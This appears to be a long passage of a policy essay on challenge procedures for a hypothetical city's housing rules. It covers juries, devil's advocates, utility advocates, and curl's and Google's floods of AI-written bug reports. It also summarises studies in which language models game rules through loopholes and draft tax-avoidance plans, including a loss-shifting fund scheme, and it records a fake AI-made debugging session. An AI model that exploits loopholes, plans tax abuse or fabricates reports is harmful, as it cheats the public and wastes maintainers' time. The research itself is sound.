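AI models can often reproduce the voters' rulings. Wen and colleagues gave five models with web access 259 disputed questions, and the best matched the final ruling 89.58% of the time. This measures agreement with the voters, who may have been wrong. The models were much worse at predicting from a market's rules whether it would be disputed. The best was right 57% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mostly from unclear or changing events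 and less from the wording of the rules. A city could therefore expect some disputes over rules that looked clear when the council wrote them.

Kleros uses a small jury for each dispute instead of a vote open to every token holder. The parties pay deposits to cover the jurors' fees, and the winner gets the deposit back. Prospective jurors stake Kleros's own token, and a program draws jurors by lot, with better odds for larger stakes. Jurors who vote with the majority share the fees and part of the minority's stakes. The losing party can pay to appeal to a larger jury. In September 2025, Kleros reported that the test version of its new court had reached 100 cases (Kleros, 2025).

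Both systems reward voters for ending up on the winning side. When the question is who won a football match, the easiest way to do that is to find out and vote accordingly. A juror deciding whether monthly renewal defeats the purpose of housing aid would be forecasting other people's opinions, like Abramowicz's traders. If she thinks it does but expects the other jurors to disagree, she makes more money by voting with them.

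## Appointed devil's advocates and standing representatives

Bounties and challenge markets depend on volunteers. If nobody thinks the developer's proposal is worth studying, the tenants have no one to defend them, however large the reward. The city could avoid this by making it somebody's job to object.

A review body could appoint a devil's advocate to argue against every proposal. It could hear from a sincere dissenter, someone who already believes the proposal is harmful. Or it could set up a permanent office to represent people who can't easily represent themselves, such as tenants on housing aid. Such an office doesn't have to oppose every proposal. If a developer offered to pay for evening appointments, a tenants' representative would support the plan, but a devil's advocate would have to find something wrong with it.

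A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so his objection gives the adjudicator no reason to suspect one plan more than another. The city also loses the benefit of challengers who choose their cases. The advocate is therefore useful only if he finds evidence that others would miss or makes the adjudicator think harder about the plan.

### The Catholic Church's promoter of the faith

The original devil's advocate was a Catholic Church official whose formal title was promoter of the faith. When the Church considered a candidate for sainthood, one official argued for the candidate and the devil's advocate argued against, perhaps by claiming that the reported miracles were fraudulent. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an article by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth in *Spirituality & Health*, dates the practice of looking for everything negative about a candidate to 1587.

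The devil's advocate was only one of several safeguards. Barro and McCleary (2011) describe the others in *Saints Marching In, 1590-2009*. In 1588 Pope Sixtus V created a department in Rome to verify miracles and virtues, and medical examiners took part for the first time. The Church normally waited 50 years after a death before it considered a petition. From 1590 to 2009, beatification came an average of 118 years after death.

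Pope John Paul II changed the canonization procedure in 1983. Local bishops now open a case and gather the evidence, and an official in Rome supervises the written report. *Martyrs and Confessors* (McCleary and Barro, 2022) describes the new process as a collaborative historical investigation. The promoter of the faith now chairs a meeting of theologians and no longer has to argue against every candidate.

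Beatifications rose enormously. McCleary and Barro count martyrs, who were killed out of hatred of the faith, separately from confessors, who lived virtuously and died in other ways.

| Period | Confessors beatified per year | Martyrs beatified per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1588 to 1977 | 0.7 | 5 |
| John Paul II (1978–2005) | 12 | 40 |
| Benedict XVI (2005–2013) | 12 | 97 |
| Francis (2013 to 2021) | 10 | 165 |

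Several factors besides the loss of its critic could explain why the Church approved so many more candidates. The reforms of 1983 also cut the waiting period from 50 years to five, and the number of miracles that a confessor needed at each step from two to one. The popes also had aims of their own. McCleary and Barro interpret the surge as a response to competition from Pentecostal churches and, under Benedict XVI, to the decline of religion. John Paul II beatified many people from regions that had few saints, and often traveled there to hold the ceremony.

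The timing also counts against the simple explanation, because most of the proportional increase in beatifications under John Paul II came before the Church weakened the advocate's role. Barro and McCleary's totals imply that he beatified 26 confessors under the old rules, between his election in October 1978 and the end of 1982. That is about six a year, nine times his predecessors' average. His rate after the reforms was about 13 a year, so the whole package of reforms can account for roughly a doubling at most.

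It's hard to tell how much each reform contributed to that doubling. The shorter waiting period probably had a small direct effect, because 16% of the confessors beatified from 1983 to 2009 had died less than 50 years earlier, compared with 13% before. Requiring fewer miracles may have mattered more for confessors. But martyrs needed no miracle for beatification under either set of rules, and their numbers rose too. The weaker advocate may therefore have contributed, but popes often beatify martyrs in large groups, such as victims of the Spanish Civil War, so a few decisions can change the average.

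Barro and McCleary infer that the standards for beatification fell markedly. Even if standards fell, that wouldn't show how accurate the old advocate was. He might have stopped unworthy candidates or delayed worthy ones for a century, and we have no independent measure of holiness to settle the question.

The Church later tried something closer to sincere dissent. When it was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. He complained, among other things, that she wanted to convert people to Catholicism. According to Spirituality & Health, the Church listened and decided that his argument was irrelevant, though Nemeth suspects that it improved the scrutiny. Likewise, even perfect evidence about missed appointments won't help a challenger in the city if the adjudicator thinks the constraints on housing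 aid protect only the amount of aid and the right to claim it.

Another reason the Church's experience is of limited use to the city is that a developer can rewrite his plan after every ruling, whereas a candidate for sainthood is dead and can't change his life to suit the rules. The Church could also take a century over a case, much longer than a city can.

### Assigned and sincere dissent in experiments

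Nemeth had long doubted that assigned disagreement could substitute for sincere disagreement. In 1998 she and three graduate students at Berkeley began to test this. Groups of four sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight ranges between "$1 to $75,000" and "over $525,000". The researchers knew from earlier tests that everybody would favor a low amount.

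The messages each participant received were scripted. In some groups, all the others seemed to agree with the participant. In the rest, one person argued for high compensation. Participants were told either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases.

Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers recorded whether each thought was original or a paraphrase, and which side it favored. People who had faced a sincere dissenter generally had the most original thoughts and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the position they already held. An adjudicator who already favors monthly renewal could likewise spend the devil's advocate's speech thinking of replies to it.

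Perhaps the participants discounted the advocate because they assumed he didn't believe what he was saying. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this in four versions of an experiment. In the first, the group knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the position he argued. In the second, they knew he disagreed with it, and in the third, they didn't know his real opinion. In the fourth, the dissenter hadn't been assigned the role and appeared sincere. The dissenter was always an accomplice, who typed the same comments over eight rounds of discussion about a management problem. The participants then suggested as many solutions as they could.

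Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. The three kinds of devil's advocate made no significant difference, even when everyone knew the advocate believed the argument. Nemeth suggests people treat a role-player differently because they can't persuade someone playing a part to change position.

This is discouraging for any city that hopes to get the benefits of a sincere critic by appointing one. But an adjudicator's position is somewhat different from the participants'. They were equals trying to reach agreement, while a judge listens every day to lawyers whose private opinions are unknown and doesn't need to win them over. The scripts also removed the most important part of a challenger's work here, finding the harm, so neither experiment could show whether an assigned advocate would search more or less thoroughly than a sincere one.

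*Creating contrarian teams*, a Business Standard excerpt from a book on group decisions, points out that a devil's advocate has little to gain from attacking the majority view hard, and often doesn't. The city could tie the advocate's pay to successful challenges, as the economic theory of advocates recommends, but this would tempt him, like a bounty hunter, to attack sound proposals.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, used a problem with a correct answer. They asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates, and divided the information so that a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew. When all three members initially preferred the same wrong candidate, the group almost never found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed at the start did better, even if nobody initially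 preferred the right candidate, and better still if somebody did. Disagreement seems to have helped mainly by making people discuss the information more intensively.

This is closer to the city's problem, where a tenant may know the warehouse's shifts and a clerk may know how many appointments the renewal office can offer, but neither can tell from this alone that thousands of people will lose their aid. In the experiment, though, nobody was trying to hide the answer, and the disagreement came from people's own preferences. When 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three, groups whose members really disagreed at the start were also better at avoiding a one-sided search for information than groups that used a devil's advocate.

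Some evidence favors assigned critics. In a 1990 meta-analysis, the management researcher Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticized an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. Schwenk compared assigned criticism with no criticism, while Nemeth mainly compared it with sincere criticism. An assigned advocate may therefore be worth having when no sincere critic is available, although Nemeth and her colleagues found no benefit even then.

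These experiments measured people's thoughts, their ideas or the quality of their decisions. None tested whether a judge can detect a harm that a proposer has deliberately hidden. It is probably safest for the city to look for someone who believes a proposal is harmful before assigning a devil's advocate.

### Critics inside government

An office that represents a group can have some of the advantages of both a devil's advocate and a sincere objector. Its staff have a duty to appear, as a devil's advocate does, but they can choose their cases and often believe in them.

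*Regulatory Contrarians* (McDonnell and Schwarcz, 2011) gives that name to officials whose job is to criticize a financial regulator. They have privileged access to the regulator but are independent of it in budget, staff or priorities. They study its work, report on its failings, and have the standing to get a hearing but no power to decide.

McDonnell and Schwarcz describe four kinds of contrarian, which the city could adapt to housing aid. An ombudsman would take up the complaint of a tenant the renewal office turned away. A consumer representative would argue for claimants as a group, an investigator would examine how officials handled a case, and a researcher would study how well the aid scheme worked. In finance, ombudsmen and consumer representatives deal only with consumer protection and services, while the methods of investigators and researchers limit what they can cover. McDonnell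 and Schwarcz expect contrarians to only modestly reduce the risk that regulators fail to adapt to new dangers. That expectation is sensible for the city too, because an official who can only report a problem must persuade someone else to act.

### Public advocates for utility customers

The longest record comes from American offices that represent electricity, gas and telephone customers. *Perilous Proxies* (Stein, 2012) calls them proxy advocates, agencies the government creates to influence the decisions of another agency, usually the state commission that sets the prices a monopoly may charge. The advocate appears before the commission as a party, brings evidence and can usually appeal to a court. The commission can still side with the company, but it has to justify its decision on the evidence, so an expert's analysis is harder to dismiss than a customer's angry letter.

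Like the tenants, utility customers need help because each has too little at stake to pay for a case, while the companies have a great deal at stake. In 1976 Ohio's utilities spent $4.9 million on cases that won them $665 million in higher rates. The state's consumer advocate had a budget of about $2.25 million a year.

In 1923, Missouri gave its commission's own lawyer the task of defending consumers, and Maryland set up an independent office in 1924. Few states followed until energy prices rose in the 1970s. By 2012, 45 states had some form of advocate, though in many of them the job belonged to the attorney general or to a division of the commission itself. Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016) counts only publicly funded advocates whose mandate is set out in law, and lists 31 states that have one. The typical office had a budget of $2 million and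 15 employees. California's had $16.2 million and 86 employees, while Arkansas's had about $419,000.

New Jersey's Division of Rate Counsel is one of the strongest standing representatives. In 2015 it had 34 employees and a budget of $7.8 million, funded by a charge on the utilities' revenues. It receives every utility filing, can see confidential information and can require the state's utility board to open a case. In 2011 it asked the board to investigate Jersey Central Power & Light, arguing that the company was earning 3.9 percentage points more than its allowed rate of return. The board eventually cut the company's allowed revenue by 20%, which lowered the average customer's monthly bill by $5.74.

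This case comes closest, among the evidence on standing offices, to the discovery of a hidden harm. A utility can charge the prices its regulator approved and still earn too much if its costs turn out lower than expected, so customers might never notice. But the advocate could compare the company's earnings with an official figure, the allowed return. The tenants' advocate would have no such figure unless the city had already decided how many eligible people may lose their aid.

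Alberta's advocate has a similar budget, C$7.6 million, but much weaker powers. It belongs to a government department and reports to a deputy minister. It can't demand information from utilities and has to ask permission to take part in a hearing, yet in 2015–16 it took part in 44 proceedings and answered more than 30,000 inquiries. It said its work in 2013 saved customers C$38.3 million, but nobody knows what the commission would have decided without it.

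### What the advocates have changed

According to Ivey Business School's summary of their 2014 study, Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller examined all rate reviews for US electric utilities from 1980 to 2007. Regulators in states with independent advocates allowed utilities a return that was 0.45 percentage points lower on average than in states without them, which cost the average utility about 0.56% of its revenue. For a utility with $1 billion in revenue, this would be $5.6 million a year, nearly three times the budget of a typical advocate.

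The comparison may overstate the advocates' effect on prices, because states didn't create these offices at random, and a state that favors consumers may hold prices down in other ways too. Most of the customers' gain is also a loss to the companies' shareholders, so the saving doesn't measure how much better off the state is as a whole. This isn't an objection if the aim is to protect a particular group.

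It is less clear whether the benefits reach households, for whom states created the offices. In a 2002 working paper, Holburn and Spiller found that households paid 2.0% to 2.3% more in states with an advocate, while the savings went to commercial customers. By contrast, the 2014 study found that household rates were substantially lower relative to business rates where there was an advocate. The later result probably deserves more weight because it rests on 28 years of rate reviews, but the disagreement is worrying.

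Stein offers a plausible explanation for the earlier result, which is that an advocate who represents all customers hears most from those already organized, usually businesses. In 27 of the 45 states, the advocate had to defend the public interest in general, and only five states told the advocate to represent households alone. The city should therefore name the group that its advocate serves. An advocate for "residents" would spend much of their time with homeowners' associations, some of which might welcome the tenants' departure.

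Paying the costs of anyone who wants to object doesn't solve this problem. Ontario had no public advocate, and its energy regulator instead reimbursed groups that took part in hearings. In the year to March 2015 it paid them C$5.25 million, less than half of which went to groups representing households. A landlords' federation received about C$227,000.

Independence from the commission also seems to help. Stein cites a 1989 study of telephone rates that found customers did best where the advocate had a separate office, and less well where the advocate was an attorney general or a division of the commission. A division's staff depend for promotion on the people they are supposed to contradict, and an attorney general may have to defend the commission in court.

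Having a representative can disadvantage the people represented. In Arkansas, the attorney general, acting for gas customers, agreed to a settlement that included no refunds. An appeals court ruled in 2001 that the settlement prevented customers from pursuing the refunds themselves. The city could avoid this problem by letting tenants bring their own challenge when they disagree with their advocate. A developer would then also gain less by bribing the official in charge of objecting.

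### Why the federal advocates of the 1970s disappeared

Congress considered creating a consumer advocate for the whole federal government several times from 1961 onward but never did. Three smaller offices opened in the 1970s, but none lasted long.

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled air fares, had its own Office of the Consumer Advocate. In 1976 the office had three lawyers, four economic researchers and 15 support staff, with a budget of $220,000. The airlines spent more than $3 million on the board's proceedings that year. The office could appear before the board but couldn't take it to court. It took part in nine fare cases and succeeded in two. Its director told Congress that he tried to balance the interests of passengers with those of airlines and regulators, though that was the board's job rather than an advocate's. The office did better at drawing attention to complaints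 about luggage and overbooked flights.

The Office of Public Counsel served communities that stood to lose their trains when the government reorganized several bankrupt railroads in the Northeast. It was part of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroad regulator, and had a permanent staff of seven lawyers and four assistants. It also hired lawyers to hold hearings in the affected regions, report people's views to Washington and help local rail users form committees. One senator called the office an "unqualified success". That was only an opinion, but Congress was impressed enough to create a permanent successor in 1976.

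The successor, the Office of Rail Public Counsel, had far more formal independence. It had its own budget and could go to court, and its director served a four-year term. But the president had to nominate the director and the Senate had to confirm him, and well over a year passed before anyone held the post. The office at first had too little money to hire outreach lawyers. When it entered disputes about the cost of transporting coal, it consulted two trade associations, the Edison Electric Institute and the National Coal Association, instead of consumers. Congress cut its funding from $1.85 million to $1.2 million in 1980, authorized none after that year, and formally abolished the office in 1995.

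Stein concludes that independence helps state advocates but can harm federal ones, and suggests this is because the national public is larger and more varied. People in one state are easier to consult and probably agree with each other more. Stein doesn't claim to have proved this, or to have explained why some offices survive and others don't.

Three offices are too few to support a general rule, and they ended for different reasons. The airline advocate ended because Congress stopped regulating fares and abolished the whole board. The first rail office ended because it had finished its task. Only its successor lost its funding while it still had work to do. Georgia, New York and Wisconsin have also dismantled their state offices.

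The city would still face the problem that the rail office had. That office needed someone to lobby for its director and budget, but Congress had created it for people who couldn't organize and so were badly placed to do this. A council that wanted to please developers could leave the tenants' advocate post empty without abolishing it. The city could reduce this risk by paying for the office through a fixed charge on proposals, as some states do with a charge on utilities. It could also let the tenants choose their advocate. In three states, the advocate for utility customers is a nonprofit Citizens Utility Board, whose members elect its leaders.

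### Offices for future generations

Unlike tenants, people who haven't been born can't vote, complain or collect a bounty. Several countries have appointed officials to speak for them.

In 2001 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a commissioner for future generations and gave the post to Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge. He could ask government bodies for information and give his opinion on bills, and the Knesset had to allow him reasonable time to prepare that opinion. He had no veto, but he could delay a bill at an awkward moment by asking for more time, so its sponsors had a reason to negotiate with him. When his term ended in 2006, the Knesset appointed no successor, and it later repealed the law.

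Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, to a similar post in 2008. He investigated complaints, mainly about the environment, and could obtain documents and intervene in court cases. In 2012 Hungary merged its specialized commissioners' offices into a single ombudsman's office. The advocate for future generations became a deputy ombudsman with much less power to act alone.

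Wales gave its commissioner weaker powers from the start. Under the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, the commissioner advises public bodies, reviews how they take account of the long term and makes recommendations. A public body must follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to, and must publish its response. The commissioner can't block or delay a decision. The office costs roughly £1.5 million a year, about as much as a typical American utility advocate's office. It continued under a new commissioner when the first one's seven-year term ended in 2023.

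An advocate who can delay a proposal is more useful to the people he represents, but also gives politicians more reason to get rid of him. This explanation fits the Israeli case well but the Hungarian case less well, because the Hungarian merger affected other commissioners too.

The results of these offices are even harder to measure than those of the utility advocates, since there are no bills to compare. In the best-known Welsh dispute, the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, publicly opposed a plan to build a motorway around Newport. The Welsh government dropped the plan in 2019, but it cited both cost and the environment, so her influence on the decision is uncertain.

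## Whether challenge procedures can handle the volume

A utility advocate's small staff has to cover every company in a state. AI tools now let one person file dozens of challenges in a day, each of which someone has to read.

A challenge procedure needs challengers to find harms, adjudicators to judge the challenges, and somebody to repair the proposal or the constraint list when a challenge succeeds. A bounty pays only for finding harms, so a city that raises it may get more challenges than it can judge and more valid ones than it can act on.

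### The hours behind each sound challenge

Suppose an adjudicator needs eight hours to read a challenge, hear both sides and write a ruling. The city then spends 160 adjudicator hours for each sound challenge if 5% of challenges are sound, and about 53 if 15% are.

Better challenges can still overwhelm the adjudicator if there are more of them. Judging a hundred challenges with a 5% success rate takes 800 hours and finds five sound ones. Judging two hundred with a 15% success rate finds 30 sound ones but takes 1,600 hours, about one person's working year. The adjudicator uncovers three times as much harm per hour, but the city needs twice as many hours of judging. If the invented city received 1,000 proposals a year and each attracted five challenges, it would need 25 full-time adjudicators.

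### What happened to curl

The most detailed record of this problem comes from curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs in phones, cars, televisions and many online services. For several years the curl project paid outsiders who reported security flaws. *curl bug-bounty stats*, an early tally, counts 477 reports, about six a month. The project confirmed 73, roughly 15%, and paid an average award of $1,220.

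Daniel Stenberg, who created curl and leads the project, estimated that the share of reports describing a real flaw then fell from one in six to one in 20 or 30. He gave the estimate in a talk covered by Brockmeier (2026) in *Open source security in spite of AI*. Anyone could ask a chatbot to find a security problem and make it sound terrible. One report from May 2025 included a convincing record of a debugging session, but the session was fake and the function the report blamed did not exist in curl. Each report occupied three or four people, usually for about half an hour each but sometimes for as long as three hours.

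Stenberg tried several simple remedies. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, and after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying bug bounties. The project said that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to invent problems, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

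By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog, the project was receiving reports at about double the 2025 rate and confirming 15–16% of them. Nearly all the reporters were using AI.

| Period | Reports | Share confirmed | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early tally | About 6 a month | 15% | Yes |
| 2025 | More than double earlier years | 3–5% | Yes |
| April 2026 | About double 2025 | 15–16% | No |
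| One automated batch, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% | No |

Curl's experience doesn't show how much ending the bounty discouraged careless reporters. Better AI tools arrived at about the same time and could have improved the reports even if curl had kept paying. The project also moved its reporting from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub when the payments stopped, then went back in March. In his newsletter *Daniel's week* (February 12, 2026), Stenberg wrote that reports had become less frequent, but he couldn't tell whether this would last, and some of the new ones were still junk. At his talk, someone from a project that had never paid a bounty said it had seen a 600% increase in junk reports, so money can't be the only reason people send them.

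The recovery shows that people will search without being paid when searching takes little effort. But people who report flaws to curl can still earn public credit for confirmed ones, and may want to show off a new tool. The invented city can't assume anyone would get the same satisfaction from reading a housing office's staffing plan.

The work remained unmanageable even after the reports improved. In May, *The pressure* (2026) put the rate at more than one report a day, four to five times that of 2024. If each took eight hours, handling them would occupy nearly two people full time. curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July and spent the month recovering. *curl on OSS-Scanner* and earlier posts on the same blog state that in September an Anthropic researcher reported one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, using the company's OSS Scanner, a service that checks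 free software for flaws. The project brought its next release forward by two weeks to fix it. If the project had ignored automated reports, that flaw would have stayed in place.

In November the same service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers agreed that five were vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and the last came with a suggested fix that would have created the weakness it described. The fall to 11% is partly due to curl's decision to stop counting the most far-fetched problems as vulnerabilities. An adjudicator can likewise lower the success rate of challenges by raising the standard of proof.

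### The shortage of repairers

Of those 45 reports, 41 described something that needed fixing, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them. Fixes also lead to more reports, because whenever curl announces one, people run AI models on it to look for similar mistakes or something the fix missed.

The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had sponsored curl's awards, ran into the same shortage. It had put 80% of its payouts toward finding flaws and 20% toward supporting fixes. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the fund stopped accepting submissions as AI upset the balance between the two.

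Unlike these projects, the city can stop a harmful proposal by rejecting it, even if nobody has time to write a better one. Curl's flaws, by contrast, are already on people's devices. But rejection also discards anything good in the proposal. If the developer may amend his plan and resubmit it, each new version needs another round of challenges. Five versions with five challenges each would take 200 hours of judging. The city could make the developer write the amendment and pay for the next round, which would give him a reason to address all the known objections at once.

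### Google's pause

Much larger organizations have the same trouble. Since 2022, Google has paid people who report flaws in the free software it publishes, including the programming language Go. According to the program's rules page, which Markovic (2026) quotes in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on October 1, 2026. Google blamed a surge in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in early 2027.

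Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, writes that Google had already tightened its rules in March, requiring stronger proof for some reports and ending rewards for some less important flaws. The stricter rules evidently didn't stem the flow of reports. Google still accepts reports about tampering with the software supply chain, and some routes for reporting flaws in its cloud products remain open.

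By autumn, Google was paying for reports and getting mostly invalid ones, while curl paid nothing and got mostly accurate ones. This fits the theory that money attracts careless reporters, but the two may also classify reports differently. The reports Google complained about in March included real coding mistakes in parts of a program that nobody could reach, which the curl team would probably have called ordinary bugs.

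Google still uses AI to search for flaws, and one of its own systems has found more than 500 of a common type in its web applications. The city could likewise run its own search on each proposal first and publish the results, then pay outsiders only for harms it had missed. It would still have to judge everything its system reported.

### Ways to reduce the load

**Fees and bonds.** A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each report and paying $20 for each real bug. Reporters would have to be right half the time to break even, and even the people who sent curl its better reports would have lost about $7 per report. The old awards would allow a higher fee. If the award is $1,220, a careless reporter who is right once in 20 attempts earns an average of $61 per report, while a careful reporter who is right 15% of the time earns $183. A $100 fee would make careless reporting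 unprofitable and still leave the careful reporter $83 ahead per report, before the cost of their time.

The fee works because of the gap between $61 and $183. The city would need a similar gap between good and bad challengers, and would have to set the fee without knowing the figure for either group. Bonds have the same purpose, but a bond large enough to stop baseless challenges to a valuable plan would exclude most tenants.

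The city could hear people with good track records first. But most reports to projects like curl come from first-time reporters, so this could push many useful challengers to the back of the queue. A tenant, for example, may need to bring only one challenge in her life. The city might give every resident one free challenge and make later ones depend on how earlier ones turned out. Unlike curl, the city can check who people are, so a banned resident couldn't come back under a new name.

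An adjudicator could read a random sample of a large batch of challenges and dismiss the rest if none in the sample is sound. Suppose somebody files 45 challenges, five of them sound, and the adjudicator reads ten. Skipping the other 35 saves 280 hours, but there is a 27% chance that the sample contains none of the five and the city dismisses them all. Sampling is therefore better used to decide which batch to read first than to rule out whole batches.

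curl's maintainers can quickly tell that more than 90% of submissions concern less serious flaws. The city could similarly sort challenges by first asking how many tenants would lose their aid if the challenger were right. If this took 15 minutes per challenge and one in ten went on to a full eight-hour hearing, a hundred challenges would take 105 hours instead of 800. Challengers would learn to claim large harms, so the adjudicator would need to see some basis for the number.

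**Official screening.** Officials could choose which challenges deserve a hearing, but under the False Claims Act their choices also reflected who the defendant was.

**AI triage.** An AI model could read every challenge and put the promising ones first. In software, AI tools now often supply a test that reproduces the fault, which a maintainer can run. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* says Google now prefers short reports with little besides the test and the files needed to check it. But AI tools are still poor at judging how much a fault matters, as the November batch showed. The city's challengers can't supply a test that reproduces the harm, so AI triage of their claims would depend mostly on that kind of judgment.

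Since October 26, 2026, curl has asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public. Anyone can comment on whether a report is real, propose a fix or check somebody else's. The maintainers hope to share the work among more people, though they don't expect each report to take less of it. However, attackers learn of some weaknesses before users receive the fix.

Publishing a challenge is less dangerous for the city because the proposal isn't yet in force, so nobody can exploit it against the tenants. Publication also lets a bus driver confirm that no bus reaches the renewal office before closing time, and lets a second challenger see that someone has already made the same point. But it shows other proposers a gap in the constraint list, and the developer could fill the discussion with his own comments, which somebody would also have to sort.

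A city that fell behind on challenges could copy curl's July pause, but it would also have to stop adopting proposals. Otherwise, developers would submit their worst plans during the pause.

### Charging for proposals

Every challenge begins with a proposal, so the city could also reduce the load by accepting fewer proposals for consideration. Hanson noticed that a futarchy doesn't automatically do this. By the time the decision market compares adoption with rejection, people have already spent time studying the proposal and watching for threats to their interests. That time is lost whether the proposal is adopted or rejected, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A thousand proposals could each raise welfare slightly by the market's estimate, even if the effort of considering them outweighed their total benefit.

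To handle the volume, Hanson suggests charging a fee to make a proposal official and letting the market help set it. A constitution might begin with a fee of $10 million, and somebody could then propose lowering it to $10,000. Speculators would compare welfare under the two systems. In this comparison, the cost of considering the extra proposals would count, because it arises only if the fee falls.

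The correction works only if the welfare metric includes the burden of reading proposals. In the invented city, median income doesn't fall when tenants spend their evenings reading them, so speculators would choose a fee that is too low for the tenants. *Questions about Futarchy* (2005), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, makes the opposite complaint, that a $100,000 fee would shut many people out. It acknowledges that money already buys political influence, and raises the possibility that something like primary elections might be needed to reduce the number of proposals.

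Hanson adds that the government might refund the fee, perhaps with a reward, when it accepts a proposal. That would discourage hopeless proposals but not constraint-evading ones, which have a good chance of acceptance. The developer would expect a refund. The city could instead refund the fee only if no challenge succeeded, or keep it and spend it on adjudicators.

### Machines that look for legal loopholes

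Software flaws are easier to check than policy flaws, but researchers are also building AI systems that search laws. In 2022 Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme proposed Shelter Check, a version of Shubik's loophole contest in which computers look for the loopholes. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) explains that the system was meant to let researchers, legislators, courts and the US tax authority find ways of avoiding tax before accountants and lawyers did.

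One approach models the law as a game that a computer can explore. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) translated a selection of corporate and tax rules into formal logic. Their program could set up subsidiaries in several countries and license or transfer a patent between them. It tried many sequences of these moves and ranked them by profit after tax. Profits dropped in sharp steps down the ranking, though they should have been nearly equal because all the plans did business in the same four countries and earned the same revenue there. The most profitable group relied on two provisions of Dutch tax law, which pointed to a scheme that multinationals had used for years.

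The city could apply the same idea to housing aid by simulating many policies that keep the rate and eligibility unchanged and looking for those under which far fewer tenants receive money. Monthly renewal would stand out only if somebody had programmed the simulation to account for the time renewals take and the jobs tenants have. In the tax study, too, people had chosen the relevant laws and the possible moves, and the scheme was already notorious.

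Other researchers give the legal text directly to a language model. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, collected 36 known tax-avoidance strategies, each of which took an expert at least nine hours to write out and check. They gave two models the relevant laws, a taxpayer's circumstances and a goal, and asked for a plan. An expert judged that 11 of the 36 plans from OpenAI's o1-preview fully worked, as did seven of the 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

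One of o1-preview's plans appears to have been new. An investor becomes the largest participant in a pooled fund. The fund makes two opposite bets, so that one gains what the other loses. It closes the losing bet first, and most of the tax loss goes to the investor. The other participants then put in more money, which increases their shares. When the fund closes the winning bet later in the same tax year, most of the taxable gain goes to them.

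The models were worse at judging strategies than their successes suggest. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each known strategy so that it could no longer work, three newer models still called 12 to 20 of the 36 broken versions potentially viable. The models also graded plans that other models had written, and their grades agreed poorly with the expert's. The best correlation was 0.48, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A city that used such a model to filter challenges would send many bad ones to the adjudicator and probably drop some good ones.

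Models may also need help knowing where to look. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, struggled to find a contradiction in US tax law without an expert's guidance. The study recommends using language models to translate statutes into formal rules and a logic program to test those rules for contradictions. But that test would miss the developer's proposal because it doesn't contradict any rule.

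The experiment closest to the city's problem is from June 2026. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real sets of rules that authorities had amended to close loopholes, and removed the amendments. They then trained a small open model by trial and error to score as highly as possible under the old rules. For example, a traveler earned points for arriving at the lowest fare. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, the researchers' program added a rule to close it, and training continued.

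The trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the authorities had closed, but the same model found 54% without training when the researchers took a large number of answers from it. The loopholes were public record, so the model may have already encountered some of them. On 40 invented sets of rules, which it couldn't have encountered before, the trained model found about 52% of the planted loopholes and did no better than the best simpler method. Even so, a small model that finds about half the gaps in an unfamiliar rulebook would be useful to a city that wants to test its constraint list before proposers do.

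The model would be just as useful to a developer. It usually refused when the researchers asked it directly for loopholes, but almost never when they asked it for the highest score. A developer could ask for the most profitable housing plan the rules allow and get one that exploits a loophole, without having wanted that.

Repairs were weak here too. In a longer run on five sets of rules, the model kept finding loopholes through all 100 rounds. Many of the added rules addressed the wording of the last loophole but left the underlying method available. For example, if the city banned monthly visits, a proposer could ask for a visit every five weeks. A rule about the share of eligible tenants who receive aid would be harder to get around.

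Unlike someone testing the rules, a challenger starts with a finished proposal and has to recognize what is wrong with it. When Liu and colleagues showed the trained model its own loopholes and asked whether they were exploitative, it flagged only 37%. If three challengers used different tools that each caught 37%, and the tools' mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch about 75%. The real figure would probably be lower, because tools built on similar models would tend to miss the same things. Each extra tool would also give the adjudicator more false alarms to read.

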